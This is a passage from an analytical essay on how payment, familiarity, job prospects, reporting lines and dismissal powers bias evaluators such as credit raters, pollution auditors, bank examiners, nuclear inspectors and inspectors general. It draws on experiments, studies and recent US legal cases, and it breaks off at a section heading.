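Ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a category, equivalent to S&P moving one bond in five up a full category. This lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the typical issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Ratings rose only for bonds where S&P had a greater conflict of interest, which Jiang and colleagues measured by higher expected fees or lower credit quality.

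Samuel Bonsall challenged this interpretation in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014). A company that has a contract with an agency may share more private information with it, so payment could make ratings better. He found that after the agencies began charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those of agencies that investors paid. He interpreted the higher ratings as a reflection of better information.

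Both effects could be real, since an agency can learn more about which bonds are risky and still rate some of them too generously. Private information explains improved prediction better than a conflict of interest does, but it is less obvious why private information would raise ratings particularly for bonds that brought in high fees. The change was also not random, so neither study is as conclusive as the Gujarat experiment.

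Later evidence also suggests that the amount of business at stake matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose.

Making investors pay for ratings again would not necessarily solve the problem. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers' shopping inflates ratings but disputes that ending it would make them more accurate. Investors may also prefer inflated ratings. A fund that already owns a bond may not want it downgraded, and a fund that is allowed to buy only highly rated bonds may welcome a generous rating on one that pays more interest.

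### Bias that the evaluator does not notice

The Gujarat auditors who reported measurements they had not taken must have known they were doing so. In work that requires more judgement, such as valuing a company, a stake in the result can also change what the evaluator believes. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described an experiment on this in 2002. Participants received the same information about a fictitious company and played its buyer, its seller or an auditor for one of them. The sellers' auditors reported much higher values than the buyers' auditors.

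The researchers then asked the auditors to estimate privately how impartial experts would value the company, and rewarded them for accuracy. Auditors who had exaggerated only to please their clients should have stopped at this point. But the private estimates of the sellers' auditors were still about 30% higher than those of the buyers' auditors. Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Bazerman reported in 2010 that public and private judgements in their experiments were consistent in this way, which suggests that people believed their own biased assessments.

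A 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock, Loewenstein and two colleagues helps explain how this happens. Participants worked in pairs, one representing the victim of a road accident and the other the defendant. They read about the case and were rewarded for accurately guessing how much a judge had awarded the victim. The victim's side guessed about $18,600 more than the defendant's when participants learned their roles before reading the case, but only about $6,900 more when they learned them afterwards. Much of the bias seems to have arisen as they read the evidence, so it may be too late to tell evaluators to set their interests aside when they write the report.

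These experiments used brief, artificial relationships, and professional auditors also have training, colleagues who review their work and a fear of lawsuits. But the participants had much less at stake than an accounting firm with a large client. The Gujarat results suggest that changing the arrangement can greatly reduce bias, at least when the evaluator is measuring something another person can remeasure. The value of an unusual company can't be checked in the same way, so it is more important to remove the evaluator's stake before the work begins.

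### Why disclosure can backfire

Even if evaluators do not notice their own bias, readers might still correct for it once they know who paid. Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in an experiment published in 2005. Participants estimated the value of coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jars more closely gave them written suggestions.

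Advisers who earned more if the estimate was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more if the estimate was high suggested about $20 when the estimators did not know about this incentive and about $24 when they did. Estimators who knew discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3, but this was not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their average estimate rose from about $17 to $18, and disclosure left them worse off and the advisers better off.

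Cain and his colleagues proposed two reasons. An adviser may exaggerate more to compensate for the expected discount, or may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. In follow-up experiments published in 2011, they found support for both. They also found that people discounted biased advice better when they could compare it directly with unbiased advice, which is a reason to commission a second evaluator even if the first discloses everything.

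Disclosure sometimes helps. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein reported in 2014 that advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it, apparently because they liked being able to say they had none. In 2019 Sah reported that disclosure reduced bias in settings where advisers saw putting the client first as a professional duty, as in medicine. An evaluator whose only income comes from the party it evaluates cannot easily avoid the conflict, so disclosure is least likely to help where payment is the problem.

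### When reputation keeps paid evaluators honest

The main defence of letting companies pay their evaluators is that a lenient evaluator would ruin its business. A credit rating is worth paying for only if investors trust it, so no single fee should be worth losing that trust. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, a study of ratings from 1997 to 2007, sets out this argument but notes that several papers have found that how agencies earn money affects their ratings.

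Reputation can give evaluators a reason to be strict. The study of local audit offices described earlier found them stricter with their largest clients, and even in Gujarat there was some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. But reputation restrains an evaluator only if leniency is discovered and the evaluator loses business as a result. A company that wants to reassure sceptical investors has a reason to hire a strict auditor, because investors may charge it more for capital if it hires a lenient one.

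The old system in Gujarat met neither condition. The public could not see the reports, nobody regularly repeated the measurements, and the regulator already distrusted auditors, so a plant gained little by hiring an honest one. Plants still bought audits, even though the audits were worthless, because the law required them to submit one.

Complex financial products create a different problem, because rating mistakes may take years to appear. A rating agency can earn fees on risky mortgage bonds throughout a housing boom, and the people who approved the ratings may have left before the bonds default. When many bonds fail together, the agency can blame the economy. There are also few large agencies, so issuers and investors may keep using one whose reputation has suffered. Duflo and her colleagues accept that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but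 they conclude from recent American history that this incentive is not enough without regulatory oversight.

### Paying evaluators from a pool

Pooled funding keeps an evaluator's fee from depending on what the evaluator finds. The evaluated parties, or a government, pay into a common fund, and someone independent of these contributors assigns the evaluators and pays them from the fund. Suppose 20 factories each pay $5,000 a year into a fund that spends $100,000 on inspections. If one factory gets a bad report, it still owes its $5,000, and the inspector still receives the fee.

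A pooled fund works only if factories have to contribute and their contributions do not depend on the inspection results. If factories can leave whenever they like, the fund has to keep them satisfied, and a factory that pays half the total can put pressure on it by threatening to leave. The fund must also choose the inspectors. If factories still choose them, lenient inspectors will continue to attract more work, even though the fund pays them.

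Even a compulsory pool depends on whoever sets its budget. The factories could together lobby for a levy too small to pay for proper measurements, without influencing any single report. This is harder when a formula in law sets the levy than when the levy is negotiated every year. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a board to oversee the auditors of American listed companies. It funded the board through a compulsory levy on those companies but required the securities regulator to approve the board's budget.

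A pool can also remove useful incentives. An inspector who gets the same fee for careful and careless work may do as little as possible, so the Gujarat experiment included back-checks and later a bonus for accuracy. Random assignment also means that a new evaluator has to learn how the organisation works, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for longer than a year.

Businesses may resist losing control over who evaluates them. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to certain complex bonds, but the final Dodd-Frank Act required a study of the idea first, and issuers continued to choose their agencies. Gujarat found it easier to change its system partly because, 3ie reports, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the old one did not work. Two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the Gujarat model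 but had made no changes by 2019. Neither had a system of outside auditors to reform.

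## Evaluators who work alongside the people they rate

Pooled fees and random assignment stop an evaluated party from buying a finding, but evaluators can still grow fond of the people they assess or come to rely on them. The risk is greatest for evaluators who work on the evaluated party's premises, but regulators still place them there because on-site evaluators learn more. An inspector who visits a power plant twice a year mostly sees what the staff have prepared. An inspector with an office there can walk into the control room at night, notice a pump that has been out of order for a month, and ask the mechanic about it. After five years, the inspector and the mechanic may also be friends, which creates a familiarity threat.

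Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that on-site evaluation is common in nuclear power, banking and meat production. They argue that evaluators on site have more context and can more easily investigate something unexpected. Anthropic has likened the outside evaluators it hosts to resident bank examiners.

### Resident bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

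Teams of examiners watch the largest American banks all year, often from desks in the banks' own offices. Smaller banks are visited every 12 or 18 months. Some examiners work for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and others for the regional Federal Reserve Banks. The law lets an OCC examiner look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath.

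It is a crime for a bank to give its examiner a gift or for the examiner to accept one. The same law bans loans, except for credit cards and a mortgage on the examiner's own home. Ethics rules restrict examiners' ownership of bank shares.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has at least two full-time inspectors with an office at each plant, according to its *Resident Inspector*. The agency's predecessor began testing this arrangement in 1974. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident sped up the programme, and every operating site had resident inspectors by 1981, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

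Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulations require a plant's owner to give resident inspectors free office space and immediate access to anywhere regular employees can go. Employees may not warn each other that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. Inspectors, their spouses and their young children may not own shares in nuclear companies on an NRC list. The general rule for federal employees allows an inspector to accept gifts from a plant's owner worth up to $20 at a time and $50 a year.

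### Deference without bribery

In 2009 William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision before the financial crisis. Dudley gave Beim, a former banker who taught at Columbia University, a team of eight senior staff. They felt free to be blunt because the report was meant to stay internal, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014). A government commission on the crisis later published it.

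Beim's team heard that examiners had been too deferential to banks, although nobody had bribed them. Staff said that the people who managed the relationship with a bank relied on its executives for information and so were reluctant to challenge them. One person had seen this happen within three weeks of starting the job. The New York Fed's habits made the deference worse. Examiners looked for consensus before raising a concern with a bank, and the concern tended to weaken with each round of discussion. Employees who disagreed with their superiors often kept quiet.

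Bank examiners have a legal right to see everything, but they still need a bank's goodwill because they have to know what to ask for. A bank that resents its examiners can answer each request slowly and literally, while a friendly one may mention a problem before anyone asks. An examiner might reasonably let a small fault pass to keep the information coming. But the examiner will need more information next month, so the reason to be lenient never goes away. In the earlier model of softening, the bank's cooperation is part of the gain *B*, and a ban on gifts does not reduce it.

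The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra as an examiner in 2011 and dismissed her in 2012. In one of her recordings, made after a meeting in which examiners had questioned Goldman Sachs about an unusual deal, an examiner suggested reassuring the bank to avoid discouraging it from disclosing such things in future. When journalists published the recordings in 2014, the New York Fed rejected the allegations about its supervision.

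Beim had also studied the New York Fed's examinations in 1997, according to PropertyCasualty360. He recommended that examiners spend more time learning about banks' businesses and monitor the banks continuously instead of examining them once at the end of the year. This was sensible advice, but it meant more contact with the banks. The 2009 report can't show how much of the deference came from that contact, because it relied on what staff remembered after a crisis and did not compare resident examiners with visiting ones.

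### Banks with two supervisors

An examiner's leniency is hard to measure because banks can choose their supervisors. A bank with a national charter answers to the OCC, and one with a state charter answers to its state's banking department and a federal agency. The mortgage lender Countrywide changed supervisors in 2007, after its previous supervisors had become more critical of its business. If banks like Countrywide move to lenient supervisors, those supervisors will have the weakest banks, and a simple comparison of ratings will be misleading.

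Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, compared the ratings that state and federal supervisors gave the same banks. Under a 1994 law, state supervisors took turns with either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) to examine many state-chartered banks every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks. The schedule did not depend on a bank's health, so a bank in decline was no more likely to be examined by one supervisor than the other. Any consistent difference between their ratings therefore had to come from the supervisors, including any effect they had on how the bank behaved.

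The data covered 1996 to 2010. Examiners rate a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on six aspects, such as its capital and its management, and give an overall rating on the same scale. The table shows which supervisors changed the overall ratings.

| Change in rating | Federal supervisors | State supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3, 4 or 5 | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

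A typical bank's rating therefore got worse after a federal examination and partly recovered after the next state one. The difference was largest for the rating of management, which leaves the most room for judgement. Some banks began adjusting their accounts in the six months before federal examiners were due. This would have made the federal ratings more favourable, so the true difference in strictness was probably larger.

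The later history of the banks suggests that the federal examiners were not too harsh and that their stricter ratings contained a useful warning. Banks were 40% more likely to end up in severe distress when the gap between their federal and state ratings was one standard deviation larger. States with more lenient supervisors also had more bank failures. These findings are correlations, and Agarwal and colleagues accept that the ideal number of troubled banks is not zero.

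They tested three explanations for the states' leniency:

- **Concern for the local economy.** The gap grew by about 50% when a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher. A bad rating can lead to a closure or a merger, which costs jobs and makes it harder for local people to borrow.
- **Lack of resources.** States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more examiners with over five years' experience, were less lenient. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference.
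- **Corruption.** Convictions of a state's officials for corruption did not predict leniency towards its banks, and neither did a ranking of states' integrity laws.

State supervisors were also more lenient with large banks, which pay them higher fees. This looks like the conflict of interest that affected pollution auditors in Gujarat, but large banks also employ more people and are harder to understand, so the leniency fits all three explanations.

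The study mostly covers small banks that examiners visited, so it does not measure how working alongside a bank's staff for years affects an examiner. But it does show that evaluators can be lenient out of sympathy for the people a bad rating would hurt, much like the New York teachers who raised marks. Moving an examiner to another bank in the same state would do little to reduce that leniency.

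Oversight was also weaker when the two supervisors took turns than when both took part every time. When banks moved from joint oversight to the alternating schedule, their ratings improved relative to those of similar banks whose supervision had not changed.

### Examiners who leave for banks

An examiner who hopes to work for a bank has a reason to please it. To see whether this explained the states' leniency, Agarwal and colleagues collected examiners' CVs from a networking website and calculated the share in each state who had later found jobs in finance. States with a higher share were stricter. When the share was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal ratings was about 25% smaller. The researchers suggest that banks hire the most capable examiners, who are also better at finding faults. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) had still listed capture by the industry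 among the explanations in the first version of the working paper.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi reported in 2014 that more bank regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. This suggests that banks hire regulators for their understanding of the rules rather than to reward past favours.

However, an examiner could be lenient only with the bank where he or she wants to work, and a state's average would barely change. Studies of individual decisions have found this kind of favouritism in other fields. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia reported in 2016 that credit analysts inflated the ratings of companies they later joined, relative to other agencies' ratings of the same companies. In 2018 Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them.

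Both sets of findings can be true. Examiners may work harder in general because they could get a job in the industry, but be more lenient toward a particular bank that might hire them. If so, a ban on joining the whole industry would do more harm than good, and it makes more sense to restrict examiners from joining banks they have recently examined.

### The one-year cooling-off period

Section 1820(k) of title 12 of the U.S. Code, which Congress added in 2004, bars senior examiners, for one year after leaving their agency, from taking pay from certain banks they examined or from companies that control those banks. The ban covers work as an employee, officer, director or consultant. Four federal agencies adopted joint rules to apply it, according to the Federal Register's *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005).

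*Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005), in the Code of Federal Regulations, contains the Federal Reserve's version, which applies to people who were a bank's senior examiner for at least two of their last twelve months in the job. Offenders face a ban of up to five years from banking, a penalty of up to $250,000, or both. The Federal Reserve's chair can waive the restriction for someone by certifying in writing that the waiver would not affect the integrity of the Federal Reserve's supervision.

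Making examiners wait a year before taking a bank job may not reduce the temptation much. Suppose the job pays $100,000 a year more than an examiner earns, and the examiner plans to work ten more years. The wait cuts the gain from $1 million to $900,000, provided the bank keeps the job open. The rule probably works better by making the offer uncertain, since a bank that needs someone now will hire somebody else.

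Few examiners have to wait before joining a bank they have examined. The Federal Reserve widened its definition of a senior examiner in 2016, but its inspector general still found the definition unclear in *The Board Should Finalize Guidance to Clearly Define Those Considered Senior Examiners* (2020). The Federal Reserve's current guidance, *Revised Special Post-Employment Restriction for Senior Examiners* (2021), covers only examiners who have a leading role at one institution and spend more than 70% of their time on it for at least two months in a row. A specialist who has worked inside one bank for years without leading the team can join that bank the day after leaving the job, as can someone who has led examinations of that bank and several unrelated ones at once.

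If any Federal Reserve examiner takes a job with an institution they examined in the previous twelve months, staff who did not take part in the examination must review the examiner's work papers, normally within 60 days. They look for signs that the examiner went easy on the bank to get the job, such as a proposed criticism the examiner removed without good reason. This review raises *p*, the chance of exposure, without barring anyone from taking a job. But the work papers may not show questions the examiner chose not to ask.

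### Does rotation improve audits?

Rotation limits the time an evaluator and the party they evaluate have to get used to each other. The table lists the main US limits and the rules on evaluators later taking jobs with parties they evaluated.

| Evaluator | Longest stay | Job with the evaluated party afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lead examiner of a large national bank | Generally about five years | Not for one year |
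| Resident nuclear inspector | Ten years, with exceptions | Allowed, but the law limits how the inspector may represent the plant to the government |
| Lead partner on a listed company's audit | Five years, then five years away | If the partner takes a senior financial job too soon, generally within a year, the firm can't do the audit |

The partner who reviews the audit must also leave it after five years, and other important partners after seven. The audit firm can stay indefinitely. The European Union goes further and generally makes listed companies change audit firms after ten years, although member states can allow longer.

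Researchers disagree about whether changing partners helps. Peter Carey and Roger Simnett studied Australian audits from before rotation was compulsory and reported in 2006 that partners who had stayed more than seven years were less likely to warn that a struggling client might fail. In China, Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang found in 2014 that auditors made clients correct their accounts more often in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the successor's first year. The new partners seem to have noticed problems, and the departing partners seem to have had more corrections made because they expected their successors to check their work.

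In the largest American study, reported in 2021, Brandon Gipper, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz found that audits did not get worse over a partner's five-year term, and that bringing in a new partner had little benefit. This is reassuring about five-year terms, but it doesn't show that a partner could safely stay for fifteen years, because none of the partners were allowed to stay that long.

Changing the whole audit firm looks worse than changing only the partner. In 2004 Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy reported that fraudulent American accounts were more common in the first three years of an audit firm's work for a client, and that long relationships did not seem to increase fraud. A later study of Italy, where listed companies must change audit firms, found that the quality of audited accounts was lower in a new firm's first three years than afterwards. A new partner can learn how the client's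 business works from the existing team and its files, while a new firm has to learn this from the client.

### Why the NRC lengthened its inspectors' tours

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used to move resident inspectors after five years. In 1997 it began raising the limit to seven years to give inspectors more time to gain experience, although its staff thought the five-year rule had helped keep them objective (NRC, 1997). In September 2025 the commissioners raised the limit to ten years. NRC's *Inspection Manual Change Notice 26-028* (2026) extended the ten-year limit to inspectors at nuclear fuel facilities.

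This time, the commissioners changed the rule to address "continued difficulty" in filling the posts, according to Safford (2025) in *Staff Requirements*. Resident inspectors live near their plants, and Commissioner Hanson (2025) noted in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* that the old rule forced them to move at least every seven years. A bank examiner in New York can switch banks without moving house, so rotation is much less disruptive there.

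Handing over to a successor takes relatively little time. At fuel facilities, NRC (2026) guidance allows about three months for the old and new inspectors to work together, which is 3.6% of a seven-year tour and 2.5% of a ten-year one. A bigger loss is whatever the old inspector knows but does not think to mention, such as which alarms the operators have learned to ignore. If experienced inspectors resign to avoid moving, the agency loses their knowledge of every plant they have worked at.

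From 2024, one NRC manual allowed exceptions to the seven-year limit on inspectors' tours while another did not. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that such inconsistency could make inspectors appear to have a conflict of interest. The agency responded by removing the limit that had no exceptions, and exceptions are still allowed now that the general limit is ten years. Its staff argued that existing safeguards would detect any inspector who lost objectivity during a longer tour. In their decision, the commissioners asked for a later study of how the changes affected recruitment and retention, but not of how they affected objectivity.

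### Review by colleagues from elsewhere

Those safeguards are mostly checks by people who don't work at the plant. NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism, so inspectors who are too harsh also lack it. A manager from the regional office talks to the inspectors several times a week and should visit one of his or her plants every quarter. Managers must watch each inspector at work once a year if practicable, and record the inspector's objectivity in the annual appraisal. They consider, for example, whether the inspector checks what the plant's staff say and whether the facts support the findings.

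Each resident inspector must also spend at least a week a year inspecting another site, which gives them another plant to compare with their own and costs much less than moving a family. In its review of 2025, NRC (2026) gave a red rating, the worst of three, to its measure of "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience". This is a poor result for one of the safeguards meant to make longer tours safe, though it does not show that any inspector had become biased.

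Senior managers also ask the plant's executives what they think of the inspectors. An executive may know that an inspector is rude or badly prepared, but can also complain about one for finding too many faults. The NRC tells managers to check whether such complaints are valid before acting on them. Managers should perhaps also look into why they hear only praise.

A manager who relies on reports and phone calls gets most of the information from the person under review, which is the same problem the World Bank's desk reviewers have. Inspectors who visit and examine the equipment themselves come closer to the back-checks in Gujarat. Since 2010, the Federal Reserve has also had staff from Washington and several Reserve Banks compare the largest banks it supervises with one another, so the team overseeing a single bank no longer has the only informed opinion of it.

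In March 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted changes that keep two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant but should make visits by regional inspectors less frequent, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026). The commissioners also decided to send the team that checks how a plant finds and fixes its own problems every three years instead of every two, with two fewer members.

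The NRC justifies the cuts by saying that plants' performance has improved since 2000 and that some inspections took a lot of work but produced very few findings. Safer plants would produce fewer findings, but so would inspectors who had become too comfortable with the plants they inspect. Visits by outsiders are one of the few ways to tell which explanation is right.

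## Reporting lines and protection from dismissal

A nuclear plant manager who dislikes an inspector's report has no say over the inspector's budget or career, because the inspector works for a separate agency. But internal evaluators depend on their own organisation for pay and staff, and a bad finding may embarrass the people who make those decisions.

### Control without an order

A department's head can reduce the number of faults an evaluation office finds without asking it to change its reports, even if every report is honest. In a department with 60 programmes, 12 of which have serious faults, an office big enough to examine them all will find all 12. If the head halves the office's budget and it picks 30 programmes at random, it will find about six. If the head picks the 30, the office may find none, because there are 48 sound programmes to choose from.

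A superior who reviews drafts can also hold one back until after the decision it was meant to inform. If the office's only software specialist leaves and the head doesn't hire a replacement, nobody will be able to check the software. An evaluator who can't get the records has to write that the evidence was insufficient, which sounds much milder than "failed".

An evaluator's integrity is little defence against such measures, because they prevent an unfavourable finding instead of changing it. Dismissal in the middle of an investigation can do the same, but fear of dismissal also pushes evaluators to soften their findings. In the earlier model of softening, keeping the job becomes part of the evaluator's gain *B*, and every dismissal reminds the successor of the threat.

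### Two offices that also report to Congress

Congress has tried to protect some internal evaluators through dual reporting, in which they report to both Congress and the head of their department. Under a 1978 law, inspectors general audit US federal agencies and investigate fraud and misconduct in them. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a post Congress created in 1983, oversees tests of whether new weapons work when ordinary troops use them in realistic conditions. Section 139 of title 10 of the U.S. Code sets out the director's position.

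| | Inspector general of a large department | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | By the president with the Senate's consent, regardless of party | The same |
| Supervisor | The department's head or deputy head | The Secretary of Defense |
| Access | The department's records, plus subpoenas for documents that outsiders hold | The Defense Department's records and data on weapons tests |
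| Regular report | Twice a year to the department's head, who must forward it to Congress within 30 days | Once a year to the Secretary and Congress at the same time |
| Removal | By the president, who must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons | By the president, who must tell Congress the reasons |

The head of a department supervises its inspector general but generally may not stop an audit or investigation. In a few departments, including Defense, the head may do so for reasons such as national security, but must explain the decision to Congress. The head can add comments to the inspector general's regular report but cannot change it. If the inspector general reports an especially serious problem, the head must send the report to Congress within seven days.

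The law also gives inspectors general some protection against budget cuts. The president's budget must show how much each one asked for, and an inspector general can tell Congress if the president's figure would substantially inhibit the office's work. Inspectors general may not accept cash bonuses, so a department head can't reward a mild report with one.

Inspectors general are advisers as well as critics. The Pentagon's inspector general is the Secretary of Defense's principal adviser on fraud, waste and abuse, as Senator Warren notes in a letter. A Secretary might reasonably want to trust such an adviser, which makes it harder to object when a new administration wants its own person in the job.

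The testing director's main protection is the right to take a view to the Secretary without the approval of anyone else in the department. The director is also independent of the officials who buy weapons. Before 1983, the armed services largely tested the weapons they were trying to buy. Billions of dollars were at stake, and the services had the same conflict of interest as a manager who rates his or her own project.

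The director's reports directly affect funding. A major weapons programme may not go beyond limited early production until it has completed operational tests and Congress's defence committees have received the director's report on them. The department can still buy a weapon after a bad report, so the director can delay full production but not veto it. Even a delay can do little to limit how many are built. The F-35 fighter's maker had already delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft by the time full production was approved in March 2024.

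### The dismissals of January 2025

Presidents have always been able to remove inspectors general without proving misconduct. Ronald Reagan dismissed all those in office when he became president in 1981, then rehired some. Congress later required presidents to give 30 days' notice and reasons. During his first term, Donald Trump gave little reason for dismissing inspectors general except a loss of confidence. According to Law & Crime, a judge linked these dismissals to a 2022 amendment that requires a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons".

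On 24 January 2025, Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general by email. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025) puts the number at 17. The two-sentence email cited "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, and the agencies then cut off the recipients' access to buildings, devices and networks. Congress had received no notice. The senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee asked for the notice and reasons but had received no response by September, CBS News reported.

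Eight of the dismissed officials sued. According to TribLive, the government's lawyers replied that the president could remove inspectors general "at any time and with no preconditions", because the law puts the duty to notify Congress in a separate sentence from the power of removal. On this reading, the dismissal is valid even if the president breaks the rule by not notifying Congress.

In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it obvious that Trump had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate the eight inspectors general. An injunction requires irreparable harm, and she held that losing 30 days in the job did not qualify, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). The president could also have reinstated them, given proper notice and dismissed them again a month later. Reyes did not decide whether Congress may impose the notice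 rule, or whether the eight were owed other remedies such as back pay. She paused the case until the Supreme Court had ruled on the president's power of removal. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that in July 2026 she told both sides to prepare for the next round of motions.

The reasoning shows that a notice period gives little protection if a court measures the harm only by what the official lost. The notice was for Congress, which lost a month to ask what the inspectors general were investigating and whether the president had a bad reason for removing them. A stronger law could prevent a dismissal from taking effect until the notice period ends, though a president could challenge that as a limit on the removal power.

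### What the remaining staff could do

Some critical work continued after the dismissals. In March 2025 the Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon inspector general's office to examine how Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had used the messaging app Signal to discuss strikes in Yemen. A career deputy was running the office in place of the dismissed inspector general. In a report published that December, the office found that Hegseth had broken department rules and created a risk to American forces.

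The request from Congress probably helped, because the office couldn't quietly drop an inquiry that senators of both parties were waiting for. It is harder to know whether the office avoided subjects nobody in Congress had asked about.

During the inquiry, Hegseth ordered an overhaul of how the office handled complaints, which he said people had used as a weapon. House Oversight Democrats (2025) wrote to him that experts saw the overhaul as a "coordinated assault" on oversight and whistleblowers. The overhaul changed no findings, but investigations often begin with a complaint, so whoever controls how complaints are screened partly controls what the office investigates.

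Withholding funds can also interrupt publication. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld money from the council that serves all the inspectors general. The council hosted many of their websites, which went offline until it received some of the money. Many inspectors general temporarily had nowhere to publish, although the law still required them to.

### Cutting the Pentagon's testing office

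In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the operational testing office from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader), ended its contractor support and replaced its acting head. In a memo, he justified the changes by citing an internal review, which had found that the office did redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require, and that this work slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He also put the savings at more than $300 million a year.

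There is a reasonable case for a smaller office, since the armed services have their own testing organisations and a slow test can leave troops with an older and worse weapon. But removing "non-statutory" work is riskier than it sounds, because the law requires a report on whether a test was adequate but barely specifies how many people should watch the test or check the data. An office can therefore meet every legal deadline with reports based mostly on what the programme's own staff told it. The World Bank's desk reviews have the same weakness.

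CNN reported, citing unnamed sources, that the cut came partly because the office planned to oversee tests of Golden Dome, the president's missile defence project. The Pentagon's stated reasons did not include this. Even if the report is wrong, the law lets a Secretary cut the office's staff when it is about to oversee tests of a project the administration favours. Section 139 requires the director to have "sufficient" staff but gives no number, and the director's own supervisor judges what is sufficient.

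The cut's effect on weapons is hard to measure. Many programmes the office oversees take a decade or more, so a fault that a larger staff would have caught in 2026 might first appear in combat in the 2030s. A fall in the number of critical findings would be as ambiguous as it is at nuclear plants. Back-checks of test reports from before and after the cut would be a better measure, because they would show how many serious problems each report missed.

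### What the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter*

Unlike the heads of many other agencies, the inspectors general and the testing director never had strong protection from removal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer and competition law, and the president could dismiss its five members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, because her service did not fit his administration's priorities.

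In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that President Trump was entitled to dismiss Rebecca Slaughter, a Federal Trade Commission member, without cause. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that Congress had relied on to protect the heads of dozens of agencies from dismissal. Justice Sotomayor's dissent lists some agencies whose heads will probably lose that protection, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which employs the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's distinct history.

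The ruling does not settle how far down an agency the president's removal power reaches. The court did not expressly address "inferior officers", who work under an agency's head, and it left aside specialist courts such as the Tax Court. The Congressional Research Service warns in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) that the decision may also affect civil servants and administrative law judges.

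An agency can remove an administrative law judge only if the Merit Systems Protection Board finds good cause. Before *Slaughter*, critics objected that this created two layers of protection, because the agency could not freely dismiss the judge and the president could not freely dismiss the board's members. In 2010 the Supreme Court had struck down a similar arrangement at the board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. *Slaughter* probably removes the board members' protection, which makes the judge's look less unusual. But the court reasoned that the president must be able to remove anyone who uses his power, and that counts against the judge's protection too.

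A judge's formal protection could also survive but be worth less. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) points out that the president can tell an agency's head to remove a subordinate, and that a head who wants to keep the job will probably comply. The judge could appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, but if *Slaughter* covers its members, the president can dismiss them too. The law that bans agencies from rating these judges would then matter much less, because a superior who can dismiss a judge has little need to give a bad rating.

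Lower courts have begun to consider the dismissal of more junior officials. In July 2025, the Justice Department dismissed Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor with excellent appraisals, citing the president's constitutional power. In *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (2026), Judge Furman had to decide whether Congress could limit such dismissals. He ruled that such dismissals violate both civil service law and the separation of powers, according to *Judge* (Wagner, 2026).

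Immigration judges are bringing similar cases. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* reported that in autumn 2026 a federal appeals court would consider the dismissal of two of them. *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge* (Wagner, 2026) reported that in December another court allowed an immigration judge's challenge to proceed. If the government wins these cases, many more evaluators inside the executive branch will depend on a superior's goodwill.

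### The case for free dismissal

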